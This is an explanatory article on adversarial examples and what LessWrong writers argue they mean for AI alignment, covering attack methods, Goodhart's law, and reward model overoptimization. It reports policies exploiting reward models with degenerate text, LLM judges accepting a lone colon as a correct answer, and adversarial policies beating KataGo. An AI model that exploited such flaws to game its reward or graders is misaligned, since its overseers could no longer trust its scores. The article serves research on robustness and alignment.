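# What adversarial examples imply for AI alignment: the LessWrong arguments

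## What are adversarial examples, and why do neural networks have them?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a trained model's output differ greatly from people's judgment. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had recognized the subject now labels it an ostrich. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites about the risks of advanced AI, disagree about what this weakness implies for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One question is whether the ease of fooling image classifiers is evidence about machines that learn human values.

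### How an attack works

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on a given example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each weight, and the training algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead takes the gradient with respect to the input, here the pixels of an image, then moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.

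The first paper on the subject, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, relied on an expensive search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can still read digits with that much distortion. On a colour photograph, shifting the pixel values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was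 enough to change the predicted label.

A linear model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker changes each input by 1/255, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, this takes the classifier from 95 percent confidence in the right answer to about 5 percent.

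If each input instead moves by 1/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel. The typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, which changes the 95 percent by less than a tenth of a point. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root. For this image, the worst-case shift is 388 times the random one; for a model with ten inputs, it would be about 3 times. A model with many inputs can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size. Real networks show the same gap. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, a set of reading-group slides, reports two results from Szegedy's paper. Crafted distortions of average size 0.063 reduced accuracy on digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51 percent.

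Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to apply. The success of their one-step attack supported that view, but later measurements count against it. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its attacked copy should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the networks it examined bend more along the direction of attack than along a random direction. So the linear example explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up, but not why training leaves real networks with directions in which they do.

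### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The LessWrong debate draws on two explanations, and Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) relies on both. The first, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that attacks often exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. The paper defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. If an image $x$ has a label $y$ of either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging change the attacker is allowed to make. A faint texture might be useful for telling cats from dogs in ordinary photographs but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training selects only for accuracy,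 so the network learns such textures along with ears and tails.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training.

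A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that the alterations had slightly strengthened some visible traits of the new class. That effect cannot explain the result of a harsher version of the experiment, in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, say, became "cats". Anything visible in the images then pointed to a wrong answer, and a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the real test. The network still scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that carries over to ordinary photographs.

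This also explains why an attack built against one network often fools another with a different design and training data. Two networks can easily learn the same faint pattern, but unrelated bugs would be unlikely to coincide. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this explains every case. They point out that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some attacks do exploit plain errors.

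### Imprecise boundaries in high dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with no hidden patterns to find. A network had to tell whether a point came from the inner or outer of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

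A simpler network let them see what had gone wrong. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid,

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The ellipsoid separates the spheres perfectly only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, and the network still made no errors in 20 million samples. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the network in effect averages the coefficients, and those that are too large make up for those that are too small. An attacker looks for a point that lies mostly along the bad axes. With 50 million training points, the same network got every coefficient right.

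Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any classifier on this task misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a 1 percent error rate in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.1. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a patch of errors around one pole extends almost to the equator and is close to most points.

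It is doubtful how far this carries over to photographs. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at a distance of 1.3, much nearer than the geometry requires. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists later theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier, but only under assumptions about how the images are distributed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that geometry alone likely doesn't explain the adversarial examples found in practice.

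The two explanations have different implications for how to fix the problem. More data of the same kind fixed the network trained on the spheres. It might not fix a network that relies on faint textures, because those textures would predict the right label in the new data too. Such a network has learned the task it was given, and the failure appears only when we compare which inputs it treats as similar with which ones people do.

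### Training against attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it, with the correct labels attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

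The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $J$ is, as before, the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker adds to the image whichever change $\delta$ in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes makes this loss largest. The set might contain, for instance, all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this worst-case loss over pairs of image and label from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of natural examples. The defender then looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

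No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly computes the gradient, changes the image slightly to raise the loss, and moves the image back into $\mathcal{S}$ if the change took it outside. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46 percent accurate under this attack. They also found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones.

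The formula assumes that the defender can write down $\mathcal{S}$ and knows $y$ for everything in it. This is easy for small pixel changes, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog after slight changes to its pixels.

### Learned scores and Goodhart's law

The alignment argument concerns networks that assign scores. A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, and training adjusts the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to get high scores. More generally, a value model is any learned function that scores outcomes or plans by how good they are.

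Whoever optimizes such a score runs into Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In current use the law holds that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four ways in which this happens, mostly with examples from basketball, where height is a proxy for ability:

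- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who may be much shorter.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances, where the old relationship fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), whose experiments pushed reward models past the point where true quality starts to fall, gives the case of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
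- Adversarial: another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

An attack on a classifier is adversarial Goodhart by definition, because someone chose the input to cause the error, but the flaw it exploits often looks like extremal Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a version of extremal Goodhart in which a learned approximation is accurate in the region the data came from, and selection then moves away from that region. The labels overlap because Garrabrant defined one type by the agents involved and the others by statistics, as *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* observes. "Extremal" also doesn't fit every case, since the misclassified points on Gilmer's spheres were as typical as any others.

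Sören Mind (2017), in a comment on *Conditions for Goodhart's curse*, argued that if a neural network estimates how good a state of the world is, an AI system can adjust the state to raise the estimate, which is the standard problem of adversarial examples. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, considered the analogy only an intuition pump, because the system in the Goodhart case is looking for inputs with a high score, not inputs on which the model does badly. On this view, the two cases share only the fact that models make errors somewhere. The objection has some force, since an outcome can score highly because it is excellent. How far a top score reflects the outcome's actual value depends on how the model's errors are distributed and how hard the system searches.

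The simplest case is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named and analysed. Suppose that all the options are equally good and that the error in scoring each one is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average. The highest score, however, belongs to whichever option had the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler's own example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options and an expected error of 0.85 for the winner. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives the figures for longer lists:

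| Options | Winner's expected error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

This is the regressional type, which Garrabrant calls by far the most benign. The chooser overestimates how good the chosen option is, but the choice itself isn't a bad one. If true quality also varied, with the same bell-shaped distribution as the error, the best-scoring of a million options would score about 6.9. Half of that score would come from true quality, and picking the top score would still be the right policy.

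The conclusion changes when errors have heavier tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, in which score equals quality plus error, but gives the error a power-law distribution with a heavier tail than quality has. Score and quality are then negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so beyond some point a higher score suggests a worse option.

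Both calculations also assume that the options are drawn at random. In the linear example above, the best of a million random perturbations would shift the classifier's score by about 0.07. Following the gradient shifts it by 5.9 in one step. That is 388 standard deviations out, farther than any feasible amount of random sampling would reach.

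## Why might optimization break a learned model of human values?

The argument that carries adversarial examples over to alignment puts plans in the place of images. An agent considers plans, and a value model scores them much as a classifier scores photographs. In steps:

1. Developers train a value model on outcomes and plans that people have judged, and it scores new cases of the same kind accurately. This is an empirical claim, and the argument grants it.
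2. An agent scores a vast number of plans with the model and carries out the one with the highest score. This is an assumption about how the agent works, and some alignment researchers reject it.
3. Some of those plans get scores far above their true worth. This is empirical, and adversarial examples are the main evidence for it.
4. The search ends on one of the overrated plans and not on a good one. Part of this is logic, since choosing the highest score always favours overrated options (the optimizer's curse). Whether the overrating outweighs real quality is empirical.
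5. Therefore accuracy on ordinary cases does not make the model safe to optimize. This follows from the other steps.

Suppose that a model badly overrates one plan in a million. A test on 10,000 random plans would miss the problem 99 percent of the time. A search through a billion plans would include about a thousand of the bad ones, and if even one of them outscores the best good plan, the agent picks a bad plan. The example assumes what step 4 needs, that overrated plans come out on top. It also doesn't show how bad the chosen plan is, so someone who expects a catastrophe rather than a disappointing result needs a further argument.

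### The exchange over faces

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out one component, the best outcome by that description may be worthless to them. If the description omits boredom, for instance, its ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever.

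Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this shows only what happens when a component is missing entirely. Faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Nearly all the computer-generated faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com look normal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a system that learned values from data would make smaller mistakes, and more data would shrink them further. Grace also could not think of a value system close enough to ours to result from such training that would still be disastrous in practice.

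Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, answered on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what "maximally facelike" should mean. One took it to mean the most probable output of a generator, a model that turns a list of random numbers into an image and is trained so that its images are distributed like real photographs. Setting all the random numbers to zero, where their probability density is highest, gives an ordinary face, and the commenter posted one. Others took it to mean the image that gets the highest score from a classifier, which takes an image and outputs a number. Nothing in a classifier's ordinary training keeps its highest-scoring image close to a photograph. DeepDream, a program that alters pictures to strengthen a network's response, was known for its hallucinatory results.

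A critic of Grace's analogy argued that the second reading is the relevant one for an agent. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay does not want the most probable essay, which might be a single word according to a language model. The writer needs a standard of quality that still works for an essay unlike any other. A value model must also provide such a standard, and sampling typical faces does not test whether a network can do this.

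A defender replied that modern image generators combine the two. They can sample from a distribution of the form

$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\, c(x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the generator, $c(x)$ is a classifier's probability that the image fits the request, and $w$ is a weight that the user sets. At $w = 0$ the classifier has no influence and the images are merely typical. At $w = 1$ the formula is Bayes' rule. As $w$ grows, the classifier's score matters more and more, and the images become bizarre. An agent could plan in this way too, the defender suggested, with a learned model of how events unfold as $p$ and a learned judgment of value as $c$. A very large $w$ would then be a setting that nobody has to choose.

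The critic accepted that a moderate $w$ keeps images realistic but thought it would restrict planning too much, because it holds the agent to plans like those people have already tried, while most good futures look strange from the present. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces could not be steered into producing good faces. The defender answered that a planner could extend its range by retraining on its own plans. They disagreed about how far useful plans must depart from familiar ones, which is an empirical question that pictures of faces can't settle.

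Grace is right that networks can learn a complicated concept without losing a major part of it, and worries from around 2009 about writing values down by hand do not apply to them. But a network can have a small average error and still make a large error somewhere, as the one trained on Gilmer's concentric spheres did. A learned model of human values could do the same without having a flaw as simple as "a little too much justice".

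The website made its portraits with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a classifier called the discriminator. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the discriminator then trains on those images with the label "fake". So the faces come from optimization against a learned score, but training keeps correcting that score. One commenter predicted that if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the images would turn strange. Correcting the discriminator is easy because every generated image is fake by definition. A value model has no such automatic labels. People would have to judge the new plans, and, as another commenter pointed out, they are much better at recognizing faces than at recognizing good worlds. It may be easier to find a plan that merely looks good to them than one that is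 good.

### Squiggles and useful features

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents the argument as a debate between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir uses Yudkowsky's word "squiggles" for irregularities in a learned function that ordinary test data do not reveal. He argues that arithmetic has one right answer for a network to converge on, but a messy task like being good does not, so whatever function training finds for it will have squiggles, "which kill you when optimized over by a powerful AGI" (an AI with general, human-level abilities or better).

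Simplicia replies, first, that messy tasks may have more definite solutions than they seem to. For example, word2vec and FastText are programs that represent English words as lists of numbers, and their lists look unrelated. But if we describe each word by its similarity to a fixed set of other words, the two descriptions nearly agree, even though the programs learned from different texts. Second, Simplicia cites the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that attacks often exploit patterns that do predict the right answer. If squiggles come from the data and not from some defect of neural networks, adversarial training has a better chance of removing them.

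The second reply is more useful for fixing the problem than for justifying trust in the score in the meantime. An optimizer will exaggerate such a pattern whether or not doing so improves the outcome, which is another case of causal Goodhart. The fix also depends on finding the failure. The characters discuss a game-playing system that learned to go to the right-hand edge of each level because the coin it was meant to collect was always there in training. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixes this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have identified that failure beforehand, and expects that someone will have to do so with very powerful systems.

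Simplicia also mentions networks that learned to read digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. This worked as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. The result is reassuring if human judges are careless, but less so if they share a bias, since the most common label can then be wrong.

### What happens to reward models

Developers have been optimizing learned scores for years, so steps 3 and 4 can be tested on a small scale. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. They varied a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$:

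$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ give every output the same probability, and it grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that were rare under $\pi_0$. With a weaker penalty, the policy moved further from $\pi_0$ and the reward model's scores rose, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimized summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

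Human judgments are expensive, which made it hard to measure the whole curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. The researchers used its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

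They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

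The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain from optimization, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls back to zero at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the height of the peak and its distance. Doubling $d$ quadruples the KL divergence, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for $n$ answers, so a peak at 25 answers would move to about 23,000.

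$\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. With a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

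These results support both sides. The gold score fell under enough optimization, as the pessimists expected, but the decline was gradual and predictable, and better reward models delayed it. The paper also estimates the benefit of collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model during optimization. Doing this in $k$ equal stages would raise the final score by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$, or about $1.4\,\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d$ for four stages. This estimate comes from extrapolating the fitted curve, assuming the coefficients stay the same at every stage.

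The gold model in the experiment is itself a network, so the study does not cover errors in human judgment. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

### When a penalty on distance fails

A KL penalty does the same job as a moderate $w$ in the dispute about faces. If a developer maximizes the average score $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the best policy is

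$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

which is the formula for guided image generation with $e^{r/\lambda}$ in place of $c^w$. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely if the errors in the score have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

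Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a score above $s$ is $1/s^2$, and that the very high scores are all errors. The chance of a score above a million is therefore one in a trillion. A policy that produces such a score once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score of at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.02. If it instead produces a score above 100 million once in 10,000 answers, the average is at least 10,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.003. By continuing this pattern, the policy can raise its average score without limit while staying as close as we like to the starting policy, and its average true quality hardly changes.

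This doesn't work with normally distributed scores. Raising the average by one point through rare outputs with a score of 10 requires a divergence of about 5, while slightly shifting the whole distribution requires 0.5. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is thin-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality too, without limit if quality has no upper bound. This happens because the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ splits into one part for the error and one for quality.

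When they measured the tails of existing reward models, the results were consistent with thin tails. Other sources of reward might still pose the danger the theorem describes, but these models showed no sign of it. Thin tails alone don't prevent optimization from lowering the gold score, however. If errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, but in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton it fell. Together, these results suggest that the independence assumption is the weak one, although the two teams studied different reward models. Errors seem to grow in the region where optimization takes the policy, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

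### Attacks on judges, and how close the analogy is

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers collapsed into short stock openings with no solution after them. The judge was supposed to compare each answer with a reference solution, but it kept marking these openings correct. The researchers then tried such strings on other judges, including leading commercial models, which often accepted "Thought process:" or even a single colon as a correct answer. They also trained a judge with 20,000 additional answers, each cut to its opening sentence and labeled incorrect, which almost eliminated the false passes.

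In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for reward model failures. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write poor answers that differed from the reward model's training data but still got high scores. This worked even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding the answers to the training data as bad examples made reward models more robust, and policies trained with these models were less prone to exploit their scores.

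The lone colon is an adversarial example by any reasonable standard, and the collapsed training run shows that ordinary optimization can find such inputs without an attacker. This is good evidence for step 3, and for step 4 when nobody corrects the score along the way. Overoptimization in general resembles adversarial examples less closely. An attacked photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an overoptimized summary is very different from the one it started as, and anyone can see that "pls halp" is bad writing. The search methods differ too, since best-of-n selection picks from samples instead of following a gradient.

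Today's failures are easy to repair because they are visibly bad, so people can supply the correct label as soon as they see the output. In adversarial training on photographs, developers have the label before the attack begins. But if a value model rates a plan above all others and the plan is unlike anything people have tried, the people judging it may not be able to tell whether the score is wrong.

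## Do larger models and better training remove the weakness?

In a 2018 comment on a summary of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's research agenda, Yudkowsky named two critical disagreements with the agenda, one of them about how hard it is to make machine learning robust. He expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought that nobody could remove them "just by using more computing power in bounded in-universe amounts". Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis quotes both passages in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

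If Christiano is right, attacks on adversarially trained models should get steadily harder to find as the models grow, and most of the remaining attacks should also fool people. If Yudkowsky is right, a defence should hold against the attacks used in training but fail against a new search for attacks, however large the model. Both predictions are hard to refute, because a pessimist can say that a failed attack was not clever enough, and an optimist can say that a model whose defence broke was too small. It is therefore more useful to measure rates, such as how much robustness ten times the computing power adds, and whether attackers or defenders need more resources to keep up.

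### Attacks that fool people too

When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier, the changes to the images stopped looking like noise as they grew larger. For example, the attack erased part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo did something similar with photographs and then showed the results to people. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values. By this measure, two typical photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, are about 130 apart. The researchers trained classifiers to withstand changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of size up to 30. People saw the attacked images for up to 0.8 seconds, and the attacks changed their judgments as well as the classifiers'. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people.

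A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two photographs, but it is visible. Spread evenly, it moves every pixel value by about 20 of its 255 steps. The change in the linear example, which moves each pixel value by one step, has a length of 1.5.

Davis took this result as a clue that removing the weakness may be feasible. If the small changes that fool a robust classifier also fool people, the classifier probably draws the boundaries between categories roughly where people do. Adversarial examples would then come from fragile features and high-dimensional geometry rather than from a flaw in neural networks in general, and better, perhaps more expensive methods could fix them.

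A commenter on the essay cited ViT-22B, an image classifier with about 22 billion parameters, as evidence that size helps. When pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the model classified them by shape 87 percent of the time, more than any earlier model. People do so 96 percent of the time. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, suspected that the designers had deliberately corrected earlier models' preference for texture while scaling up. The reply was that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone could afford to test it. The defenders of scale in that thread granted that such models still have adversarial examples, though ones that look less strange to people.

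### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had no access to its weights. Trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the opponent won more than 97 percent of their games, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it, a danger KataGo doesn't detect until too late. Human experts learned to win the same way. When KataGo searched ten million steps before each move, the opponent still won 72 percent of the time.

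The team found this attack only after blocking another one. Their first opponent had tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, so they added a rule against early passing and repeated the search.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to the training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks along with two defences of their own. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different architecture, in case the old one was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defender:

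| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The attacker that won 91 percent of its games took 6 percent as much computing power as the defender it beat, and the one that won 81 percent took under 5 percent as much. Still, the defences made attacks harder. When the defender searched 4,096 steps, the second attacker won only 4 percent of its games, while the original attacker had won 97 percent against the undefended KataGo at the same depth. Defending against known attacks also took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing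 power as training against them.

This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, and Go should favour the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the result of each game provides a correct label. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a person. KataGo had trained on many examples but still had not learned the general idea, which an amateur picks up quickly. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether scale would eventually help, because ring positions never made up more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's own training games. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

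### Fort's proposal and its test

Stanislav Fort, an independent researcher, argued in 2024 that adversarial attacks on vision models are a small version of the alignment problem. People can recognize a tortoise, and often judge what is good, without being able to write down how they do it. They have to teach machines both skills through examples, which can leave rare errors that only a deliberate search finds. Fort wanted researchers to solve the vision problem on the way to alignment because it is easier and has established benchmarks. Fort did not expect adversarial training to solve it, because that method removes mistakes one by one from a space too large to enumerate.

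Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. Their classifier takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes a separate prediction from each of many internal layers. It then combines these predictions in a way meant to prevent a few fooled layers from determining the result.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with the defense's published code and attacked it, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. A standard set of attacks left it 62 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The defense's noise and its method of combining predictions had made the loss so jagged that its gradient no longer pointed toward the nearby errors. The researchers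 therefore averaged the gradient over many noisy runs and attacked a simplified copy of the classifier, then used the resulting images against the original. This reduced accuracy to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and 14 percent on CIFAR-100.

Their first version of the test had reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that figure to a bug that let the changes reach up to 20 times the limit. The 11 and 14 percent figures come from the corrected version. With a stronger model, Fort measured accuracy above 20 percent on CIFAR-100 and called the result preliminary. Some of the attacks that succeeded within the limit also fooled a lecture audience, which mistook a house for a road.

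The test also makes Davis's hopeful sign less reassuring. Attacks on Fort's classifier can produce recognizable features of the target class, much like attacks on Gaziv's classifiers, but small changes still fool it most of the time. A model that responds to changes people find meaningful can also respond to changes they don't. The adversarial training of Gaziv's classifiers is a better reason to trust them than the recognizable features are.

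### What size, training and reasoning time buy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much adversarial training improves robustness on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the synthetic training images, and fitted a curve to the results. Their best model was 74 percent accurate under attack, 3 points above the previous record. The curve levels off near 90 percent. From a small study, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off there, because the attack changes about one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fits.

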